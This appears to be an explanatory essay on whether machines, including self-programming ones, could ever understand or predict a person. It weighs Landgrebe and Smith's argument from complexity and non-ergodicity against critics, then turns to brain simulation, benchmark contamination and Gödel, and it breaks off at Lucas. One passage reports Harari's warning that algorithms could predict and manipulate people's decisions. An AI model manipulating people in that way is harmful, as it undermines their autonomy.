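# Will humans remain incomprehensible to machines that program themselves?

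## What would it mean for a machine to understand a person, and who says none ever will?

Whether a machine could ever understand a human being is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). A few writers hold that no machine ever will, including machines that nobody has built yet. The question has some practical importance. Companies already sell simulations of people to firms that want to try out a product before release. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what the people they serve intend or value, would like those systems to have some grasp of what people intend. But the word "understand" covers several quite different achievements, and the claim that machines will never understand people is far more plausible for some of them than for others.

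An algorithm is a procedure, such as long division, that a person or a machine can carry out step by step without using judgement. A mathematical function assigns one output to each input, and it is computable if some algorithm produces the right output for every input. Some functions are not computable. Alan Turing made the idea of computability precise in 1936, which his biographer Andrew Hodges considers his greatest achievement, above even his wartime codebreaking, according to Scientific American's *Will Computers Ever Know Everything?* Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can calculate whatever a person could calculate by mechanical rule.

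Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable numerical settings arranged in layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts these settings little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. A language model is a neural network trained mostly on text, and its basic task is to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models.

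A self-programming system is an AI system that changes its own code, training or learning procedure and then runs the changed version. Observers disagree about how close the industry is to building one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, concludes from public information that all the pieces are in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, though not yet the creative side. Yang, whom Der Spiegel (2026) interviewed, is more cautious. Developers at the AI company Anthropic say that AI writes more than 80 percent of their code, but they still have to check it line by line, and Yang does not count that as genuine recursive self-improvement. Such systems matter here because a limit on what programmers can write down about people might apply only to programmers, and a machine that rewrites itself would perhaps not depend on them.

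### Four demands

Suppose that a hospital in Bristol offers a job to Ruth, a radiographer who lives in Leeds. Will she take it, and why?

A recruitment office may only want to know how many people in Ruth's position accept. If, hypothetically, forty percent do, a machine that predicts that rate gives the office everything it wanted, and it needs no information about Ruth beyond her trade and postcode. Its mistakes about individuals do no harm as long as they cancel out. If it wrongly predicts that ten people will move to Bristol and that ten others will stay home, its total is still correct.

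Predicting Ruth herself is harder, and it is easy to mistake success with the hundred for success with her. A machine that answers "no" for everybody is right about sixty people without learning anything about any of them. The test is how far it beats that baseline using facts about the person, such as her messages, her mortgage or a long interview. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes an attempt of this kind, in which researchers combined interviews with a language model to make one software agent per interviewee. The machine doesn't need to be certain. "Ninety percent that she declines" is a respectable forecast if nine in ten such forecasts come true, so a single hit or miss with Ruth is weak evidence of how well the machine predicts.

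People who build such systems often call this understanding. Sang (2025), introducing a system called Be.FM, writes that machines "must understand human behavior", and then describes a model designed to predict, simulate and reason about what people do. That usage is fine, but it leaves out the "why" in the question about Ruth.

Suppose the machine forecasts that she will decline, and she does. Its forecast may have rested on the fact that she renewed her gym membership in Leeds last week. That is a perfectly good clue and no explanation at all. To state the mechanism, the machine would have to set out how Ruth arrives at her choice: which considerations enter, how heavily each one weighs, how she combines them. Psychologists write such accounts as cognitive models, sets of equations or programs that state how people reach a judgement or choice and that one can fit to data. A toy version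 might run as follows:

accept if *a* × (rise in pay) − *b* × (hours of travel to her mother) > 0

If pay is measured in thousands of pounds, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a £5,000 rise and a four-hour journey give 5 − 8 = −3, so Ruth stays in Leeds. If her mother moves to Bath, half an hour from the new job, the equation gives 5 − 1 = 4, so Ruth goes. Her gym membership doesn't help predict this change, because it dates from before her mother's move. A correct mechanism lets us answer questions about situations that haven't occurred, which a correlation alone does not. It doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because we could have the right equation and still be wrong about Ruth if we didn't know how ill her mother is.

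One part of understanding Ruth is knowing what the choice means to her. When she says "I can't leave Mum", an old friend may recognise a duty, a grievance against her brother, or an excuse she has used before. Another part is knowing what it would be like for her to unpack in an empty flat in Bristol. The meaning and the experience are arguably separate, and someone could hold that a machine might grasp the first without the second. No agreed test exists for either. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a language model is not embedded in the shared practices on which human meaning rests, so people can make good use of its output without any mutual comprehension, and that the difference is one of kind, not degree. If that is right, better forecasts of Ruth will never amount to comprehension of her. But the argument gives no reason to expect bad forecasts, and the paper allows that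 such systems may perform impressively across linguistic tasks.

Facts alone will not settle which of these achievements counts as understanding. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over machine understanding to different criteria. A behaviourist looks for successful performance and would accept good enough forecasts. A functionalist wants to know whether the right processes go on inside the machine, and would not count even a correct equation for Ruth as understanding if the machine had reached it in the wrong way. It seems more useful to set the word aside and establish exactly what each writer means by denying that machines can understand people.

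### What "fully" adds

Those who say machines will never understand a person usually add the word "fully", which changes the claim considerably. A full model of Ruth would reproduce everything she thinks and does in any situation, including the job offer, a war, a lottery win, or a joke that nobody has told yet. A partial model reproduces some of her behaviour, approximately and for some purposes. No finite number of successes could prove that a model is full, because it might still fail in the next situation, and one failure would disprove it. Even a full model might not explain why Ruth acts as she does. An exact working copy of her brain would turn down the job whenever she would, but the copy's owner could be as puzzled about her reasons as before.

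That machines will never have a full model of Ruth is therefore a weak claim. Her husband doesn't have one, and neither does Ruth, who may surprise herself when the letter from Bristol arrives. If "incomprehensible" means only "without a full model", then people are incomprehensible to their own families too, and the claim isn't specific to machines. It is interesting only if machines' partial models of people will stay poor, or if people have some other access to one another that machines lack. Evidence about the accuracy of forecasts bears directly on the first possibility and hardly at all on the second.

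"Never" is also ambiguous, because a limit that lasts forever can be one of practice or of principle. A limit in practice depends on the data, methods and computing power someone has available, while a limit in principle holds whatever the resources. Nobody recorded what Ruth's mother told her about leaving home when Ruth was nine. That information may now be lost forever, but the limit is one of practice because a microphone would have captured it. If Ruth's choices followed a function that no algorithm computes, the limit would be one of principle, because no amount of recording would remove it.

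### Who says never, and who says soon

Peter Denning is an American computer scientist known for his work on virtual memory. In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2027) concludes that human-level AI is out of reach because machines can never acquire tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do or take for granted but cannot put into words. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes him: "We are aliens across an uncrossable divide." He thinks the incomprehension runs in both directions, because neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read. He also warns that reliable alignment with human intentions may be impossible. He still expects networks of AI agents that fall well short of human intelligence to cause severe problems, and he ranks that danger above a takeover by superintelligent ones.

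Denning's claim bears most directly on what "I can't leave Mum" means. He also makes one claim about outward behaviour, that larger language models will not produce thought indistinguishable from human thought, which he takes to be the objective of Turing's imitation game. Predicting Ruth's answer to a job offer is a much smaller task, and his thesis does not obviously rule it out.

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reach a similar conclusion through mathematics. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue that there can be no mathematical models of the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue, so no computer program can implement such models. Since artificial general intelligence (AGI, their term for a machine that matches human intelligence across the board) would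 have to emulate dialogue, they conclude that it is impossible. In the second edition of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still hold that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, mainly that human beings are complex systems, which mathematics can model only in part. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis against its critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. As strict materialists, they make no appeal to a soul. Their main target is AGI rather than the understanding of persons, and the claim that nobody can model a whole human being is a premise in their argument against AGI.

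It is not entirely clear which kind of limit Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and that he and Landgrebe do not expect one soon. Revolutions in mathematics are rare but do happen, so that sounds like a limit in practice. In the October 2026 paper, the claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI has become "modal and universal". Yet the same paper allows that a brain might be open to simulation in principle, and rests the case on the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models one would need. The two statements are compatible only if nobody could obtain those models with any resources whatever, which is a substantial claim that needs its own argument.

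Landgrebe and Smith's argument has another gap when applied to self-programming systems. They write that the human mind cannot create mathematics adequate to complex systems, either unaided or with optimisation algorithms "developed by humans". But a system that rewrites its own learning procedure might eventually run on algorithms that no human developed. They would presumably answer that complex systems lie outside the scope of mathematics no matter who does it, which they also assert. Their argument would then depend on that assertion rather than on what human minds can or cannot create.

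The best-known statement of the opposite view comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He told National Geographic (2018) that if humans are "in principle, hackable and decipherable animals", then enough biological knowledge of the body and brain and enough computing power will yield algorithms that may understand people better than people understand themselves. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, wrote this as a formula, B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. By hacking he means knowing a person's politics, weaknesses, fears and hopes well enough to predict and manipulate their decisions, and eventually to decide for them. He offers this as a warning about dictatorships and the loss of human freedom, and gives no measurements to support it.

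Landgrebe and Smith have to deny less of this than one might think. Harari's standard only requires the system to know Ruth better than she knows herself, and since people are often poor judges of themselves, a partial model could meet it. It is quite possible that nobody will ever have a full model of Ruth but that a company will one day forecast her decisions better than she can. The two sides disagree about how good partial models can become. Neither Harari's formula nor a proof that full models are impossible settles this, but it can be measured.

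In *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?*, the political scientist José Marichal (2026) sets out the assumption behind the optimistic view, which he does not share. If algorithms can know people, he writes, then people are an engineering problem. Human behaviour is then knowable given enough data, storage and processors, and even an eccentric who fits no pattern is only a harder case. Marichal worries partly about autonomy, since a system that anticipates a person's wishes interferes with her forming them, and partly that such systems put "prediction over understanding". These are reasons not to settle for forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts will fail, and some people are betting money that they won't. The start-up Simile builds models of human behaviour from long interviews and data on what people do and buy. Its co-founder, Joon Sung Park, discussed on the podcast Latent Space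 what it would take to simulate all eight billion people on Earth. According to the episode's notes, today's leading models still fail to capture how humans actually behave.

People may also fail to understand machines. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the explanations they do get. Denning accepts that people and machines will not understand each other. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West expect only people to lack understanding. In a paper reported by TechRadar, they warn that AI agents that stay with people for long periods may capture "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging", while people understand the agents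 less and less.

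## Are people too complex for any mathematical model?

If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model a whole human being, a full model of Ruth is out of the question whatever becomes of AGI. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith reason roughly as follows:

1. A computer can only execute algorithms, and every algorithm implements some mathematical model.
2. To give a machine human-level intelligence, engineers would have to emulate in software the system that produces human intelligence, and for that they need a model that predicts the system's behaviour.
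3. That system, the human brain and nervous system, is a complex system.
4. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
5. So no program will ever reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith think "synoptic and adequate" models are unobtainable. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, takes the phrase to mean models whose predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand, though not necessarily perfect. His *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) is otherwise quite critical of the book.

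By "impossible", Landgrebe and Smith mainly mean impossible for a priori reasons of mathematics, rather than beyond present technology or forbidden by the laws of physics. Their example is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems, as Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks they confuse the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics could. They argue at length for the first claim and then assert the second, partly on the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who had tried and given up hope. Their pessimism does not show that new mathematics would fail, since physicists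 before Newton might have been just as pessimistic about motion.

Rapaport seems right about this. Landgrebe and Smith also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but physicists reject perpetual motion because it contradicts well-established laws, and no known law forbids a model of a brain. Their best chance of filling the gap is their account of complex systems, especially the formal argument they base on one feature of those systems.

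### Seven marks of a complex system

The book lists seven marks, which Simon summarises:

- The system's make-up changes, as old elements leave and new kinds of element appear.
- Its elements play different roles and interact accordingly, as the molecules in a cell do, whereas mass and velocity are all that one needs to chart the interactions in a Newtonian system.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it together.
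- It is non-ergodic, so that averages over its possible states do not reveal the path it will take.
- A supply of energy drives it and keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- It depends on context, in that the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- It is chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start may become large ones later.

Ruth appears to have most of these. Simon is not sure about chaos, since neuroscientists still debate how much of it a healthy brain contains. Rapaport points out that the book also describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable technological predictions. On that description, complex systems can't be modelled that well almost by definition, but somebody still has to show that human beings are complex in that sense, and the seven marks alone aren't enough to show it. The textbook that Landgrebe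 and Smith rely on most, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, rejects the view that complex systems are incomprehensible by nature.

Researchers in the field don't agree on a definition either. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, place complex systems between a mechanical clock, which can be predicted accurately, and a roll of the dice. They accept that such systems are inherently unpredictable to some extent, and review ways to measure that extent. Chaos shows how a system can be predictable in the short term but not the long term. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements ten times as precise extend useful forecasts by a little over three days, and measurements a hundred times as precise extend them by less than seven. Long-range forecasts soon become hopeless, but tomorrow's forecast may be excellent. Chaos is therefore a reason to doubt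 that anyone could build a full model of Ruth, which would have to get her whole future right, but it is little reason to doubt a good guess about her next week.

### A gamble that most players lose

The formal argument concerns ergodicity. If a thousand people each toss a coin once, about half of the tosses come up heads, and if one person tosses a coin a thousand times, about half of those do too. A process is ergodic when one can always make this kind of swap, so that the average over time along one path equals the average over many paths at one moment. For a quantity X that varies with time t, Landgrebe and Smith state the condition in their October 2026 paper as

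(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left side is the average of X along a single path of length T, and E[X] is the expected value, the average over all possible paths. A process is non-ergodic with respect to X if the time average never settles on a value, or if it settles on one other than E[X] for more than a negligible share of paths. They also give the older definition based on the system's states, under which an ergodic system does not divide into separate regions that its paths never leave.

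The assumption that the two averages are interchangeable comes from nineteenth-century physics. According to *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Maxwell and Boltzmann made it for systems in equilibrium, where time hardly matters. A person's wealth is usually not in equilibrium, because it grows or shrinks over the years, so the assumption fails.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure with a gamble that they take from Ole Peters, a physicist who works on economics. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The expected factor is

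½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the mean wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But anyone who plays for long enough wins about half of the rounds, and one win with one loss leaves 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the money. Spread over two rounds, that is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent a round.

After 100 rounds the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The median player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, holds 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. A player needs at least 56 wins to finish ahead, and about 14 percent of players get them. Only about one in a hundred gets the 62 wins needed to beat the mean. A few very lucky people hold most of the money, and longer play makes this worse. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) notes that, for a gamble of this kind, the probability that an individual suffers the 5 percent decline approaches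 one as time passes.

### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith think that the same trouble afflicts any machine that learns about people from data. A learning program of the usual kind looks for a function f that makes the average error on its n training examples small. This average is the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as the facts about a job offer, yᵢ is the correct output, such as what the person decided, and ℓ is a penalty for getting it wrong. Users care about a different quantity, the true risk, which is the expected penalty on a new case:

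R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows the distribution D

A low empirical risk is good evidence of a low true risk as long as the training examples and the new cases come from the same distribution D. If the program learns from D₀ and then has to work in D₁, it faces distribution shift, and its good record guarantees nothing. Landgrebe and Smith write this as

D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀

which seems to mean that the new cases include some that the training distribution doesn't cover. Human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, they argue, so the inequality will always hold for them, and nobody can ever draw an adequate sample of human behaviour. (They have a separate argument about practical intelligence, for which they think that no training data could exist, but that one concerns tacit knowledge.)

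The argument fails because a non-ergodic process can still be modelled. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet the paragraphs above contain a complete model of it, which gives the probability of every outcome after any number of rounds. Average wealth is misleading, but the modeller only has to use the average of its logarithm instead. Each round adds ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 to the logarithm, about −0.053 on average, and over a long game nearly every player's growth rate comes close to that figure. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) states the general result that when wealth multiplies from round to round, the rate of change of its logarithm is ergodic, even though wealth itself is not.

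Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their popular essay *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* likewise rests on the claim that models need regularities and that most systems don't behave regularly. If so, the lack of recurrent patterns, rather than non-ergodicity, is what would make people impossible to model, since the gamble is non-ergodic too. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need evidence that people lack such patterns. People seem to have a great many. Ruth sleeps at night, answers her mother's calls before anyone else's, and has turned down every job south of Sheffield. The only way to find out whether patterns like these add up to a good partial model is to try building one.

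Distribution shift also differs from non-ergodicity, and either can occur without the other. Wealth in Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but the coin never changes, so the odds a program learned from the first thousand rounds would still be right for the next thousand. A camera system trained to recognise pedestrians using only summer data will face a distribution shift in December, even though the seasons recur regularly. The inequality D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀ describes the camera's problem, and collecting data in winter would fix it.

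Non-ergodicity can even be harmless for predicting individuals. Suppose that half of the staff at a hospital always drive to work and the other half always take the train. The share of drivers on any morning is 50 percent, but each person's own share over time is either 0 or 100 percent, so this is non-ergodic by the older definition. A machine that knows only the hospital's average will guess right about Ruth, a member of staff, half of the time, but one that has watched her for a week will be right every morning. Non-ergodicity is a good reason not to predict a person from the average of a crowd, and in this case Ruth's own history shows which group she is in.

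Some evidence also suggests that the mathematics of non-ergodic processes helps to predict people's choices. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) compared how people choose between gambles when the outcomes add to their wealth and when they multiply it. People took fewer risks in the multiplying case, and their caution was close to the level that makes wealth grow fastest over time, as the theory had predicted. Laboratory gambles are very different from decisions such as whether to take a job, but this result is a reason to doubt that the non-ergodicity of wealth is a barrier to modelling people.

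The formal argument's one sound point is its warning about distribution shift. Ruth may face a war, or her widowed brother may move in, and no record of her life so far contains either. But the mathematics shows only that a model's past accuracy guarantees nothing in such cases, not that the model will fail. The toy equation that weighed Ruth's pay against her travelling time would still work when her mother moved to Bath, which had never happened before, because it described the mechanism correctly. To prove that modelling people is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no learning procedure ever finds a mechanism that carries over to new situations, and they don't.

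### How good a model would be good enough?

Much of the disagreement between Rapaport and his opponents is about what standard machines should meet. Landgrebe and Smith ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof, and conclude that self-driving cars cannot have it in real traffic. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either. He thinks the relevant test is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers do, counting new kinds that no human driver would cause. Landgrebe and Smith also mention failures in conversation, such as a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question or misses a pun, and Rapaport again replies that people do the same.

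Rapaport goes further and suggests that a partial model may work better than a full one. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that any agent has to ignore nearly everything around it in order to act. This seems right for acting in the world, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a full model of Ruth, because anything the modeller leaves out might matter one day.

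Landgrebe and Smith also make what Simon calls the argument from coping. They say that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, and that a machine could match them only by modelling those systems adequately, which is impossible. Simon doubts that people cope in any demanding sense. Hardly anyone copes with a hurricane unaided. When people do cope, they have the help of computer models, which are approximate. If approximate models are enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith still maintain that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. That is a fair description of people at their best, except that evolution, childhood and school have prepared their brains.

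Simon is less convincing when he cites NASA's DART and OSIRIS-REx missions as evidence that people can find sufficiently accurate approximations if they look hard enough. Space missions rely on the mechanics of the solar system, which has very little in common with human conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith can readily accept that mathematics works well there.

### Could a computer copy a brain?

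Materialists, who think that people are wholly physical, can object that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists themselves, so they cannot answer that minds are more than physical. They devote much of the October 2026 paper to this objection.

One argument that people are not too complex to model uses the universal approximation theorems of 1989, by George Cybenko and by Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some neural network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin everywhere in the region. If a person's behaviour is such a function, with situations as inputs and responses as outputs, then some network matches it as closely as anyone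 likes.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees only that suitable settings exist, not that training on finite data will find them. The theorem also covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas living things face changing situations, and it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate. These are good answers. A long enough list of questions and answers would also match Ruth's replies, but that would not make her predictable. Treating her entire history as part of the input could restore a stable function, but then no input would ever occur twice, and the function would be even harder to learn from examples.

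The other version relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense that he had in mind, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. The argument then runs as follows. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system. If one treats it as closed, its quantum state changes over a time t according to

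U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies of the system and ħ is a constant of nature. A quantum computer that had H and the initial state could therefore simulate the brain to any desired precision.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Their stronger objection is that nobody can obtain the model, even if it were computable. The simulation needs the Hamiltonian and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody has these or can measure them.

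Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of a brain would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This doesn't seem to help their case. Ruth's brain also follows a single path, and she is intelligent, so an exact simulation of it would presumably be intelligent too, which is all that AGI requires. The simulation's owner could also restart it from the same point as often as he liked, with a different job offer each time, which is very nearly what a full model of Ruth is supposed to do. Their case against simulation therefore rests on the missing data, which looks like a practical limit, though an extremely severe one.

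The problem may be less severe than the figure of 10²⁶ suggests, because a useful simulation might not have to go down to particles. Rapaport cites the physicist Frank Wilczek's remark that a balloonist has no use for the laws of motion of every atom in the balloon. Perhaps a simulation could treat the neuron as its smallest part. That would still be formidable, since a brain has about 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion connections between them, according to an anonymous reader's review of the book, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). The same reviewer notes that biologists had mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of a one-millimetre roundworm, but in 2023 they still couldn't model its behaviour. A map of the connections evidently leaves out things that matter, and nobody yet knows how many of them a simulation of a person would need.

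Simon also distinguishes modelling a kind of thing from modelling one instance of it. Meteorologists may be unable to say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, yet they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes in general do. Engineers might likewise build something with human-level intelligence that is not a copy of any particular human being. If so, the impossibility of modelling individual people would not rule out AGI. But predicting what Ruth will do is like forecasting when a particular hurricane will reach land. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore stronger against full models of individuals than against AGI, its main target.

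In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) looks for a more fundamental limit. He asks whether physics would let anyone scan and copy a person's brain, then use the copy to predict what that person will do. He is interested in what he calls Knightian freedom, a physical unpredictability so thorough that nobody could even give the correct odds. A radioactive atom lacks this freedom because physicists know the exact probabilities of its decay, even though they can't say when it will happen. A person might have it if her choices sometimes depended on microscopic quantum details of her brain, and if those details went back to features of the early universe that nobody could have recorded.

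The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics prevents a scanner from making a perfect duplicate of an unknown quantum state in Ruth's head. Aaronson, in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, explains that one can move quantum information, and even teleport it, but can't copy it as a fax machine copies a page. It is an open question whether the scan would need to be that exact. If neurons work rather like the parts of a computer, whose output doesn't depend on what each electron is doing, a much coarser scan would be enough. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* says that if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions.

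Aaronson remains sceptical of the view he explores. If it were correct, it would set a limit in principle on predicting people, which Landgrebe and Smith's arguments have so far not done. Even then, the limit would apply only to choices that depend on microscopic details. Nobody could predict Ruth's choice when she is so torn about Bristol that a single molecule could decide it, but her choice of train on an ordinary Tuesday would be as easy to predict as ever.

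### Building what nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith's argument also depends on the premise that engineers need a predictive model of a system before they can build one like it. Walid Saba, an AI researcher who thinks their book may be the strongest case ever made against AGI, disagrees. In a review for the *Journal of Knowledge Structures & Systems*, Saba (2022) first makes the familiar point that "never" is a very long time and that somebody may yet discover the mathematics that minds require. He then argues that people can build things whose behaviour they can't model. His example is a LISP program that changes its own behaviour while it runs. No general method can predict what every such program will do, because that method would solve the halting problem. Ordinary computers still run these programs without difficulty.

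The example is perhaps weaker than the point. Someone who has the text of a self-modifying program can follow it exactly, step by step, and lacks only a shortcut to the result. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that we have no such text for a brain. Language models are a better example. Their designers wrote a training procedure and never wrote an adequate theory of English grammar, but the trained network produces mostly grammatical sentences. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and call language models huge "implicit models" that capture part of a complex system. If a training procedure can find a partial model that no linguist could write down, then what mathematicians can write down does not limit what machines can contain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that implicit models will always remain partial. They may well be right, but this no longer follows from the weakness of human mathematics.

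Landgrebe and Smith might fall back on the view that a machine must itself be a complex system to be intelligent. Simon doesn't think this would save their argument, because machines can have the properties they list. A neural network's settings change constantly during training. The usual training procedure is non-ergodic, since it often gets stuck in one region of the possible settings and never visits the others, and it can come close to chaos where two such regions meet. Landgrebe and Smith observe in their book that a trained model behaves deterministically once it is in use. This is an important difference from a person, who keeps changing, but a self-programming system would keep changing too.

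Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, the reviewer for Astral Codex Ten thinks the complexity of minds may be no obstacle to AI, because people often build things they don't understand. It may instead be an obstacle to alignment, because nobody could prove that a machine as complex as a mind is safe.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Critics can also answer an impossibility argument by pointing to a machine that does what the argument rules out. AI companies publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and the scores have risen quickly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the benchmarks are unreliable, and they have collected a fair amount of evidence for this.

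Their main evidence is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. The best reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked, were near 80 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the problems and their answers had been in the training data.

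These findings affect scores in opposite ways, although Landgrebe and Smith count them all against the models. Memorising the answers raises a model's score above what it deserves, while a test that rejects correct solutions lowers it. The auditors looked only at problems that the model tended to fail, so the flawed tests they found had probably made it look worse than it was.

The comparison with SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen, gives Landgrebe and Smith more support. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith rightly add that the new problems are longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap. These launch scores are also weak evidence about systems that appeared a year later.

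Tests of knowledge have similar problems. Some commercial models could guess a wrong answer option that researchers had hidden from them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects this contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. It seems safe to conclude that public benchmarks often overstate what models can do, by an unknown amount.

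Landgrebe and Smith themselves call their conclusion asymmetric, because the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines without providing evidence that it is impossible. They also concede that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests that resist contamination, and they mention benchmarks that keep adding problems that appeared after a model's training ended.

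This concession is hard to reconcile with their prediction on the next page that properly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Taken literally, the prediction is already false. Most paragraphs that people type into a language model are new, if only in some of their words, and the model would be useless if it couldn't handle them. As support, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, which found that the reasoning models of the time broke down as puzzles became more complex. But one of those puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which is common in programming textbooks, and adding discs makes it harder without making it unfamiliar.

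A weaker version of the prediction is more plausible, namely that models do worse the further a problem is from anything in their training data. If so, a machine that has learned from thousands of job decisions should predict Ruth's answer to the hospital better than her conduct in a war, and her husband probably would too.

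## Do proofs in logic and computer science put people beyond any program?

Landgrebe and Smith compare their thesis to Turing's proof about the halting problem, but they offer no proof of their own. Other writers have tried to give one. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose start from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which are firmly established. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim a theorem about how long it would take to learn human behaviour from data. A much simpler argument relies only on a person who hears a prediction about herself and does the opposite.

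### A sentence the machine cannot prove

A formal system consists of an exact language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Batzoglou, 2021) uses the example of Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, and derives 1 + 1 = 2 in seven steps. A system is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation.

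Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system containing basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, sets out the construction. Gödel gave every formula and every list of formulas a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. "List number *m* is a proof of formula number *n*" turns into an arithmetical relation B(*m*, *n*), which the system itself can express. He then built a sentence H whose own number is g(H) and which has the form

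H: for every *x*, not B(*x*, g(H))

H is therefore true exactly when the system contains no proof of H. If the system did prove H, some number would stand for that proof. The system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove that such a number exists, which is the negation of H, and it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove H, so H is true. Batzoglou points out that the construction is an algorithm that takes any such system and returns a sentence that is either true and unprovable or provable and false.

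Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, uses this against anyone who thinks that a mind is a machine:

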